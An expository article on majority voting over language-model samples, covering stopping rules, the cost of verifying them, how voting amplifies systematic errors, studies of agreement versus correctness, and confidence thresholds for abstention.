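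Meyerson and colleagues took the formula from a classic problem called the gambler's ruin. Two gamblers start with $k$ coins each, and the loser of every round gives one coin to the winner. A gambler who wins each round with probability $p$ ends up with all the coins exactly as often as the correct answer wins the vote.

They chose the rule for its link to the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test tracks how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and stops when this ratio reaches a preset upper or lower limit. Here one hypothesis is that answer A is correct, and the other is that answer B is correct. The ratio therefore depends only on the lead, so a limit on the ratio is also a limit on the lead. No test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average than Wald's.

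### A million votes in a row

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. When asked for a whole solution at once, the leading models of 2025 reliably solved the puzzle only with up to five or six disks.

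MAKER prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy that determines the next move. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could follow instructions a million times without error, and did not test planning.

A small lead is enough for such a long task because each extra vote of lead divides the chance of an error at a step by about $p/(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.9, one more vote makes up for nine times as many steps. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. For $s$ steps and a target probability $t$ of finishing without an error, it is

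$$k_{\min}=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)}\right\rceil,$$

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. The table gives the lead for a 95% chance of a perfect run.

| Accuracy per step | Lead for 1,000 steps | Lead for 1 million steps | Lead for 1 billion steps | Average votes per step, 1 million steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
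| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 | 210 |

Voting on whole solutions would not work nearly as well. A model that gets 99% of steps right produces a perfect 1,000-step solution about once in 23,000 attempts, so two matching correct solutions would hardly ever appear.

The researchers first measured several models on a sample of steps, then chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini as the cheapest proprietary model for the job and set $k$ to 3. They estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars over the other proprietary models. MAKER discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and drew another. Responses above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long responses were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy, but it reduced the number of steps with errors in both of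 their first two votes.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 steps without an error. Each step needed at least three valid votes to reach a lead of three, so the run used more than 3.1 million votes, and nearly all of the sampling took place in the first three rounds. A weaker rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes, whatever its lead, would also have given a perfect solution. The run therefore shows that voting at every step works, but not that requiring a lead was necessary.

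Step 10,241 nearly caused trouble. The vote there took 18 samples, with three candidates competing. The two wrong candidates contained the same illegal move, after the model had read one peg's disks from the wrong end, but they described the resulting position differently. MAKER required exact matches, so it counted them separately. If no other answer received a vote, the correct one had between 8 and 10 of the 18 votes when it reached a lead of three. Had the program merged the two wrong candidates, the correct answer would have led by at most two votes and might have trailed by two. The researchers later drew more samples, and the correct answer's lead kept growing.

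A larger $k$ makes the correct answer less likely to win if the model prefers the wrong one. With two answers and $p=0.4$, the correct one wins the vote 22.9% of the time with $k=3$ and 1.7% with $k=10$. When there are several wrong answers, the correct one only needs to be more likely than each of them, but this must hold at every step. An average accuracy of 99.9% does not prevent failure if the model consistently prefers a wrong answer at one of the million steps, because a single wrong move makes the whole solution wrong.

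### Rules for an unknown accuracy

A user who does not know $p$ cannot calculate the right $k$. In two well-known rules, whether a lead is large enough depends instead on the number of votes behind it. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency. *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (Jain, Nair and colleagues, 2021) introduced PPR-1v1, named for its "prior-posterior ratio" and one-versus-one comparisons.

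Both rules use only the vote counts of the leader, $v_1$, and the runner-up, $v_2$. Let $q$ be the probability that a vote goes to the leader, given that it goes to one of these two answers. Both rules start by treating every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After the votes, $q$ has a Beta distribution, a curve proportional to $q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}$ and scaled so that the area under it is 1.

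Suppose that a question has four options and the tally is 6–1–0–0.

- **Adaptive-Consistency** measures the area under the curve above $q=0.5$, which is the probability that the leader is the likelier of the two answers. Here it is 96.5%. The usual threshold is 95%, so sampling stops.
- **PPR-1v1** measures the height of the curve at exactly $q=0.5$, where the two answers would be equally likely. It stops when the height is at most $\delta/(K-1)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error and $K$ the number of options. For a 5% error the limit is 0.0167. The height is 0.44, so sampling continues. If every further vote went to the leader, it would stop at 13–1.

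Only PPR-1v1 controls the probability of returning an answer that is not the model's mode. It is equivalent to a betting test, because one divided by the height equals the wealth of a bettor who spreads one unit evenly over every possible stake for and against the leader. At 6–1 that wealth is 2.3 units, and the rule stops only when it reaches 60. Dividing $\delta$ by $K-1$ accounts for each rival that might overtake the true mode. Jain and colleagues also prove that the average number of samples approaches the theoretical minimum as the permitted error shrinks toward zero.

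Adaptive-Consistency's 95% is instead an average over many questions. With two possible answers, it would be correct if $q$ really were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but it does not limit the error on any particular question. If a model gives one answer 51% of the time and the other 49%, the less likely answer wins the first four votes 5.8% of the time, and the rule stops at 4–0 and returns it. The rule can also stop on that answer later, so its total error on this question is well over 5%.

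The table shows how many votes the leader needs before each rule stops.

| Runner-up's votes | Fixed lead of three | Adaptive-Consistency, 95% | PPR-1v1, 5% error, four options |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 23 |
| 10 | 13 | 19 | 32 |

Adaptive-Consistency and PPR-1v1 require a larger lead as the runner-up gains votes, because a runner-up with many votes suggests the question is hard for the model. Neither requires the leader to have a majority, since both count only votes for the top two answers.

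### What the rules save and what control costs

Aggarwal and colleagues tested Adaptive-Consistency on 17 datasets. It used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a vote of fixed size, and up to 7.9 times fewer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it used an average of 10 samples instead of 40. Average accuracy across the study fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. All three models tested are now obsolete, so these figures are of historical interest.

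*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) still uses this rule, alongside a faster stopping signal. The method alternately asks the model to reason in words and to write a program that computes the answer, and it stops when the two approaches agree. On average, this settled 78.6% of tasks with two samples and reduced the total number of samples by a factor of 9.3. On held-out problems, for each of the five main models, at least 99% of the answers on which the two approaches agreed were "safe", meaning that the answer was correct or the full vote would have been wrong too. The figure therefore mostly measures how well the method replaces a longer vote.

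PPR-1v1 needs many samples to meet its guarantee when two answers are close in probability. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many it needed on 90 multiple-choice questions answered by Qwen3-1.7B. They flattened the model's stored answer probabilities to make the questions harder to settle. At a 5% error rate, PPR-1v1 needed about 46 samples when the typical gap between the top two answers was 0.61, and about 1,733 when it was 0.10. With the original probabilities and a limit of 128 samples, it certified the right mode in 88.7% of runs for Qwen3-1.7B but only 36.1% for Llama-3.2-1B.

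Many of these samples are needed because the vote counts only the answer that each chain of reasoning happens to produce. Huang and colleagues' own method reads the probability that the model gives to every option at the end of the chain, and bets on the differences. It needed about 25 samples at the wider gap and 77 at the narrower one. If the model gives nearly all the probability to one option at the end of each chain, however, those probabilities add almost nothing to the vote. The method also requires a known list of options and access to the model's probabilities. Identifying the mode more reliably improved correctness only slightly. At the narrower gap, the new method's answers were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for PPR-1v1.

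### When the provider is paid per sample

A stopping rule can save a user money only if whoever runs the vote follows the rule. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows how a provider that charges for each sample can prolong a vote while appearing to follow its stopping rule. In the paper's scenario, the provider publishes the rule and shows the user every answer in order, so the user can check that the vote should not have stopped earlier.

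Suppose the provider uses Adaptive-Consistency and the first four samples all answer A, so sampling should stop. The provider secretly draws a fifth sample, which answers B, and reports the order as A, A, A, B, A. The tally is now 4–1, which is not enough to stop, so the provider can continue until at least 6–1 and charge for seven samples or more. The model generated every reported answer, but the order is false. If the fifth sample had answered A, the provider would have discarded it and charged for four. The same trick works against a rule that requires a fixed lead of two or more votes.

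An auditor can compare how probable the reported order is under honest and dishonest sampling. Qiu and colleagues had their simulated provider run the same calculation and stop adding samples just before the audit would flag it. With an audit that wrongly accuses an honest provider at most 10% of the time, three models produced an average of 70 to 101 extra answers per question on AIME. The median was only 3 to 5, because a few questions with nearly tied answers accounted for most of the extra answers. On GSM8K, the average was 3 to 14 and the median was zero. These results are from simulations on stored answers and are not evidence that any company does this.

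Qiu and colleagues suggest pooling the evidence from many questions. A provider that cheats repeatedly then has to keep the combined evidence below the limit, which restricts how often and how much it can overcharge. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could confirm that the provider ran the procedure honestly, but these are hard to apply to models whose details the provider keeps secret. Users can avoid the reordering trick by requesting one sample at a time and applying the stopping rule themselves, since the provider then has to deliver each answer before it knows whether the user will ask for another.

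## When most samples agree on a wrong answer

A stopping rule saves samples, but at best it returns the same answer as a longer vote. If a model tends to repeat the same mistake on a question (a systematic error), more sampling can make that mistake more likely to win the vote.

### A wrong answer with a probability of 55%

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that the model gives the wrong one with probability 0.55 and the right one with probability 0.45. The probability that the wrong answer gets more than half of $n$ samples is

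$$\sum_{j>n/2}\binom{n}{j}\,0.55^{j}\,0.45^{n-j}.$$

| Samples | Wrong answer has a majority | Right answer has a majority | Tie |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | – |
| 5 | 59.3% | 40.7% | – |
| 40 | 68.4% | 21.3% | 10.3% |
| 200 | 91.1% | 6.8% | 2.1% |

A user who takes one sample is right 45% of the time, while a user who takes the most common answer from 200 samples is right about 7% of the time. Requiring a majority hardly helps, because with two options it rejects only ties. At 40 samples, about 76% of majority answers are wrong, and at 200 samples about 93% are.

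### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Most tests mix questions that a model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong. In 2024, Lingjiao Chen, Davis and colleagues showed in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* that a vote's accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of calls grows. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chen's group traced this to the mix of easy and hard questions within a task. That explanation doesn't depend on the models of the time.

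The formula for adding two voters at a time shows where the turn comes. Take the earlier example in which a model is right 90% of the time on seven tenths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Going from $2m+1$ samples to $2m+3$, the accuracy gained on the easy questions divided by the accuracy lost on the hard ones is

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.8\times 0.09^{\,m+1}}{0.3\times 0.2\times 0.24^{\,m+1}}.$$

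The ratio is 3.5 for the step from one sample to three, 1.3 for the step from three to five, and 0.5 for the step from five to seven, so accuracy peaks at five samples. Accuracy on the easy questions soon levels off because their votes are nearly certain to be right, while accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling slowly long after that.

A more recent model shows the same pattern. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B judged whether an AI agent's coding work met the items on a checklist. On the 19.8% of items that it usually judged wrongly, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three and 2.4% with seven. Accuracy with nine votes is necessarily 0%, because the researchers used the same nine judgments to identify these items.

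Overall accuracy can rise slightly even when voting loses many questions this way. Yang and colleagues found that voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 7.5% to 7.8% of questions for the small Qwen model and on 3.8% for Gemma. They recommend reporting questions won and lost separately. Bahuguna found that voting lowered two small models' accuracy on most problems in a hard science test.

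With an odd number of samples, voting can at most double a model's error rate over a whole test. Let $e$ be the probability that one sample is wrong on a given question. If $e$ is below one half, the vote is wrong with probability at most $e$. If $e$ is one half or more, $2e$ is at least 100%, so the vote's error rate cannot exceed it. The vote's error rate is therefore at most $2e$ on every question, and averaging over the questions gives the same bound for the whole test.

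*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) had models check maths solutions that the researchers had altered. With voting, one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores fell from 76.30% to 32.04%. The paper attributes the fall to a wrong rule of thumb that voting reinforces. But if the scores are plain accuracies, the error rate nearly tripled, which the limit above rules out for voting over the same kind of sample. In that case, something else must have differed between the two conditions. For example, the single answers may have come from greedy decoding.

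If similar questions with known answers are available, sampling two answers to each can show in advance whether voting will help. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) considers questions with two options. A vote over three samples is guaranteed to beat a single sample if pairs of samples with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers.

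Suppose that two models each get 75% of single samples right on 1,000 questions. The first always gets the same 750 questions right and the other 250 wrong, so voting doesn't improve its accuracy. The second has a 75% chance of being right each time it answers any of the questions, so a vote over three samples raises its accuracy to 84.4%. One sample per question can't distinguish the two models, but two samples can. The first model gets both samples wrong on 250 questions and never gets just one right, while the second gets both wrong on about 63 questions and just one right on about 375.

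### Ding's audit of agreement

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement among a model's samples shows that its answer is correct. The data came from 53 students in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 samples at a time from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, 265,000 in total. These models date from April 2025 and are several generations old. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, and from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

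Ding used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how the leading answer's vote share in each set of 50 samples related to whether that answer was right. The correlation is 1 if a higher share always goes with a better result and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table gives results for four of the six groups. The figures for mini without chain-of-thought prompting come from the group that the students ran alongside GPT-4.1 on the same questions.

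| Model | Average agreement, GPQA | Vote correct, GPQA | GPQA sets with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

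GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than the smaller models' samples did, but its answers were slightly less accurate than mini's. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA sets, and 48% of those agreed answers were wrong. So about 37% of all its GPQA sets had strong agreement on a wrong answer. A rule requiring a majority, or even four fifths of the samples, would have accepted those answers.

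Many of these errors recurred when different students asked the same question with different prompts. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. This happened to every student who tried the question on 28% of the GPQA questions, and to at least one student on half of them. A few questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, so not every case is the model's mistake.

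The students wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 GPQA questions, with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than mini's did, 89% to 82%, and each model's vote was right on 48% of the questions. The difference between their correlations was too small to be reliable in a test of this size.

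### Agreement on a letter

Samples can agree on option C because the model recognizes the right answer or because it tends to choose the letter C. To separate these explanations, Ding gave mini and GPT-4.1 the same 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. If a model were choosing by content, its winning letter would change when the text of its chosen answer moved to a different letter.

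When the answer options were shuffled, the text of mini's winning answer stayed the same across the orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% or 16% of the time, whatever text was there. Shuffling also lowered the accuracy of mini's vote from 50% to 29% and of GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although these drops are uncertain with so few questions. Some of the agreement in the main audit was therefore agreement on an option's position rather than its text.

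Shuffling the options for every sample would split votes that depend on position, but it would not remove a preference for wrong content. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) asked each question with the options in eight orders. When reproductions of a model called Jev chose the same content in all eight orders, that content was correct in only 30.2% to 66.3% of cases, depending on the reproduction, and position cannot explain those errors.

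### Where agreement is informative

Agreement still had some value in Ding's audit. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of group and test, from 0.20 to 0.59, and it stayed positive when Ding allowed for several students answering the same questions. In every group, it was higher on AIME than on GPQA, where wrong answers can more easily match by chance.

The GPQA figures also imply that high-agreement answers were wrong less often than the rest, though GPT-4.1 still got almost half of them wrong. For mini with chain-of-thought prompting, 28% of the answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong, compared with about 62% of the rest. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 48% and about 65%.

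Agreement can also help decide when to stop sampling, even where it is a poor reason to trust the result. In Ding's simulations, stopping early when the samples agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% on average without changing the vote's error rate, because the wrong answers that would have won after 50 samples also won with fewer.

How well agreement predicts a correct answer also depended on the model in *NoisyCoconut* (2026), which added noise to a model's internal reasoning and took votes over five of the resulting answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, answers with two of the five votes were right 39% of the time, those with three 49% and those with four 76%. For gpt-oss-20B, accuracy rose only from 33% with two votes to 37% with four. Noise produces a different kind of variation from ordinary sampling, so these results are only indirect evidence about self-consistency.

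*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured whether AI agents took the same sequence of actions each time they attempted a task. Consistent agents were more often correct overall, and for three of the four models tested, this held after the researchers controlled for task difficulty. But in 52 of the 61 cases where an agent was consistent on a hard task, its answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent of the four, so consistency may help identify the better model without reliably showing whether its answer to a particular hard task is correct.

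### How much a fixed preference explains

When a wrong answer wins with 80% of the votes, the model may be more likely to give that answer than any other on that question, as in the 55% example. Alternatively, samples drawn together may agree more than any fixed set of answer probabilities would predict. Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations using Ding's published data and new samples of their own.

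They measured the winner's average share of the votes across all sets of samples in which a wrong answer won. They then used other sets on the same question to estimate how often the model was right and how its wrong votes were divided. With those probabilities, they simulated independent votes and kept only the simulations that a wrong answer won. They define coverage as the simulated winner's share divided by the real winner's share. Coverage of 100% means that a fixed preference accounts for all the agreement.

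| Models | Test | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4.1 family | GPQA Diamond | 81–93% |
| GPT-4.1 family | AIME | 59–78% |
| Five open-weight models | Both | 100–106% |

The open-weight models were two sizes of Qwen3.5, two sizes of Gemma 4, and Qwen3.8-27B. Values slightly above 100% arise because a preference estimated from a few sets of samples looks more lopsided than it is. Zhang and colleagues checked this by simulating models with known preferences. The preference also has to be specific to the question. When the researchers instead spread the wrong votes evenly over the possible answers, coverage for the GPT-4.1 family was only 34% to 55%.

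The lower coverage for GPT-4.1 on AIME may come from the students' different prompts. Suppose half the prompts lead a model to give wrong answer A 90% of the time, and the other half lead it to give wrong answer B just as often. The pooled votes split about evenly between A and B, so the simulated winner gets only about half the votes, while every real winner gets about 90%. Coverage would be about 56%, even though the samples for each prompt are independent. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary from one set to the next, the simulations produced more than enough agreement to match the AIME results.

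The comparison between model families has the same weakness. All the GPT-4.1 data came from many students using their own prompts, and all the open-weight data came from a single procedure, so the gap could be due to either the models or the way the data was collected. The method also does not show why a model prefers an answer. High coverage could result from a misconception learned in training, a misleading question or a wrong answer key.

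A different prompt may fix some errors that more samples would only repeat. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of sample sets that GPT-4.1 mini produced for the same question. The winning answer differed in 40% of the pairs on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Even when at least 98% of the samples agreed on a GPQA answer, the winner differed 17% of the time. The sets may have used different prompts, so these rates do not measure how often the winner would change by chance with a single prompt.

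Sampling again or switching methods does not always correct a wrong winner. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested models on planning workflows and examined tasks where a wrong plan had outvoted a correct one. When Qwen3.5-9B sampled its plans again, the same wrong plan won on 24 of 25 of these tasks. A second method, which branches the reasoning, produced the same wrong winner as sampling on 14 of the 15 tasks where both methods failed. With GPT-4o mini, an older model, the two methods shared a wrong winner on only 5 of the 22 tasks where branching failed.

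### Errors that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer, and the vote count gives no sign of the error. In 2025, Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples per question and defined a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that every sample matches in meaning. According to Althoubi, they found that such errors stay as common or become more common as models grow.

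Zhang and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread after grouping those with the same meaning. When wrong answers varied between samples, semantic entropy was higher for an error than for a correct answer 88% of the time. For self-consistent errors, it was higher only 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is possible because some correct answers vary a little between samples, while self-consistent errors by definition do not. They note that all four families of detection methods in the study had difficulty with these errors.

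*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar weakness in Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B among answers the models gave with at least 95% probability. Agreement among ten samples ranked a correct answer above an error 53.5% of the time for Mistral and 51.6% for Qwen. A measure of the uncertainty remaining in the model's last layer did so 68.6% and 73.2% of the time. This measure is better than chance but still misses many errors, and it requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

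Unanimity is less reliable on harder tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical question in its tests. On three standard tests, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13.4% to 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which contains expert-level questions, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

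The researchers then tried to change the unanimous answers. Telling the model to argue against its answer changed none of 746. Giving it retrieved evidence for another answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. A change is therefore a sign of error, but a weak one when most unanimous answers are right. For the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, 6.2% of unanimous answers on one test were wrong, and evidence changed 15.4% of the wrong ones and 3.7% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 unanimous answers, about 10 wrong ones and 35 right ones would change, so only about 22% of the changed answers would have been wrong originally.

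When the vote is wrong, the right answer is often missing from the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), votes over 16 responses from three models were right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time, so in the remaining cases no way of counting or weighting those responses could have selected it.

### Reasoning and newer models

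Models that reason at length make fewer errors, but their wrong answers match more often. When Althoubi switched on reasoning in the two Qwen3 models, the probability that two wrong answers to a question match rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. The effect persisted on questions that both modes got wrong, so it was not just a result of the reasoning mode getting the easier questions right.

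Reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which this could matter, cutting the share that the model got right less than half the time from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both modes. None of 280 combinations of confidence-weighting method, model and test reliably beat a plain count. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) found that one form of distillation strengthened agreement on wrong answers.

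Voting often corrects few errors in strong models' answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) drew five samples per question from leading models of 2025 on the American law school admission test. It reports that when a model missed a question, all five samples typically chose the same wrong answer. On an official 77-question test, voting corrected none of the errors of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, however, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's about 28 errors and introduced none, which raised its accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. Most of GPT-5's errors on that set were therefore not systematic.

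In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), voting lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, by 3.7% and lost 23% of the easy problems that a single sample had solved. A simple explanation is that the single sample was sometimes right by luck, on a problem where the model more often gives a wrong answer. The paper suggests instead that the model second-guesses itself when it has to produce several chains of reasoning, but each separately drawn sample is generated without access to the others.

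Models from 2026 can be so consistent that a vote changes almost nothing. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 30 decisions about legal documents. When the prompt was identical each time, voting over three responses changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. For each decision, Gemini gave the same answer all twelve times, so voting could not correct any of its errors. Thirty decisions are too few to show how often such unanimous answers are wrong in general.

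*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs represented the worst-represented group of voters no better than one run did, because the runs repeated the same errors.

### Asking several models

Combining models with different training may not solve the problem, because their mistakes overlap. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

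To test this across companies, Ding drew ten samples per question from Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on 48 GPQA questions. At first, the Claude models showed the same pattern as GPT-4.1. Opus had the highest average agreement, at 94%, but its vote was right on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Sonnet, a difference of only two questions. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 36% were wrong for Opus, 20% for Sonnet and 43% for Haiku. Sonnet's correlation between agreement and correctness was the highest in the study, at 0.74, although the uncertainty range was 0.54 to 0.90.

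Ding then compared their errors with GPT-4.1's on 46 questions. The expected rate allows for each model's preference for certain letters.

| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Because the numbers are small and Ding could not control the Claude models' temperature, the result is an early indication that models from different companies share errors, but not a measurement of how often they do.

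*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors are only part of the reason, because an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes from this that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if each question has four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

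*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the probability that every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer. No rule based on agreement can remove these errors, because they occur even when the models are unanimous. In Ding's comparison, there were six questions out of 46 that GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models all got wrong. On one of the six, all four models answered D and the answer key says B, so the mistake may be in the key.

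## Accepting an answer only above a minimum share

In its simplest form, a threshold rule accepts the leading answer if its vote share reaches a set level, such as 50% or 80%, and otherwise abstains. Requiring a majority is the special case in which the share must exceed 50%. A threshold rule can't catch a mistake that every sample repeats, but it may catch enough other mistakes to be useful. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option of rejecting uncertain cases to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for balancing errors against rejections.

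The coverage of such a rule is the fraction of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. A rule that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 of those 800 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as keeping the risk within a limit while answering as many questions as possible.

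Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it lowers the error rate only if the newly rejected answers are wrong more often than the ones that remain. A rule with 5% error at 40% coverage may be no better than one with 10% error at 80% coverage, because raising the second rule's threshold until it also covers 40% might bring its error below 5%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the threshold until two methods answer the same fraction of questions, then compares their error rates.

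### Fitting a threshold on questions with known answers

Suppose someone samples a language model's answers to 1,000 questions with known correct answers and wants at most 15% of the accepted answers to be wrong. The counts below are invented, and the last two columns give upper limits on the true error rate.

| Minimum share | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate | Hoeffding limit | Clopper–Pearson limit |
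|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 800 | 112 | 14.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% |
| 70% | 600 | 48 | 8.0% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 10.2% | 5.4% |

The 50% threshold meets the target on these questions, but may have done so by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead require the upper limit to meet the target, and then choose the most permissive threshold that passes. Here that is 70%. If $n$ is the number of accepted answers, $\hat{R}$ their observed error rate, $K$ the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ the permitted probability of choosing a bad one, the Hoeffding limit is

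$$\hat{R}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The table uses three thresholds and a $\delta$ of 5%. The Clopper–Pearson limit uses exact binomial probabilities and is usually tighter than the Hoeffding limit. For example, if the true error rate at the 70% threshold were 10.7%, 600 accepted answers would include 48 or fewer errors only 1.7% of the time, which is $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds. For a target of 10%, all three thresholds fail under the Hoeffding limit, but the 90% threshold passes under the Clopper–Pearson limit.

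Dong and Shinnou applied this procedure to semantic entropy over ten samples, not to the leader's vote share. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, using the Clopper–Pearson limit. For each of 100 random splits, they fitted the threshold on half of the questions and measured coverage and error on the other half.

| Highest error rate allowed | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
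|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 57% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 77% | 9.2% |
| 15% | 88% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 97% | 19.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 21.1% |

Without abstention, the model was wrong 21% of the time. Leaving 23% of the questions unanswered cut that to about 9%, and leaving 43% unanswered cut it to about 4%. Some models could not meet a strict target. Vicuna-7B, an older model that was wrong on 41% of the questions, never qualified for the 5% target and qualified for the 10% target in only 34 of the 100 splits.

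A threshold that barely qualifies may have done so by luck. For Vicuna-13B, a threshold qualified for the 5% target in 14 splits, and in those splits an average of 5.5% of the accepted answers were wrong. The guarantee allows for this because it limits how often the procedure chooses a bad threshold across all attempts, including those that find none. The proof assumes a list of thresholds fixed in advance and divides $\delta$ among them. The paper's program tries every score in the labelled data without dividing $\delta$, so the proof does not cover the experiments exactly as run.

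### Switching to the greedy answer

A rule can also use the threshold to choose between two methods, so that it always gives an answer. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, introduced such a rule, called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. It samples several chains of reasoning, such as 8 or 32, and returns the most common answer if agreement passes a threshold. Otherwise it returns the greedy answer the model gives without writing out its reasoning. Google tuned the threshold separately for each model on a validation set.

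The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with 32 samples per question.

| Model | Greedy | Plain voting | Routed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini Ultra | 84.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | about 87.3% | 87.3% |

Routing took Gemini Ultra just past 89.8%, the benchmark's estimate of expert human performance, while plain voting fell short of it. Routing and plain voting give the same answer whenever agreement passes the threshold, so the entire five-point gain over plain voting came from the other questions. If those made up 20% of the test, for example, the greedy answer must have been right on them 25 percentage points more often than the vote. For GPT-4, routing did not improve on plain voting.

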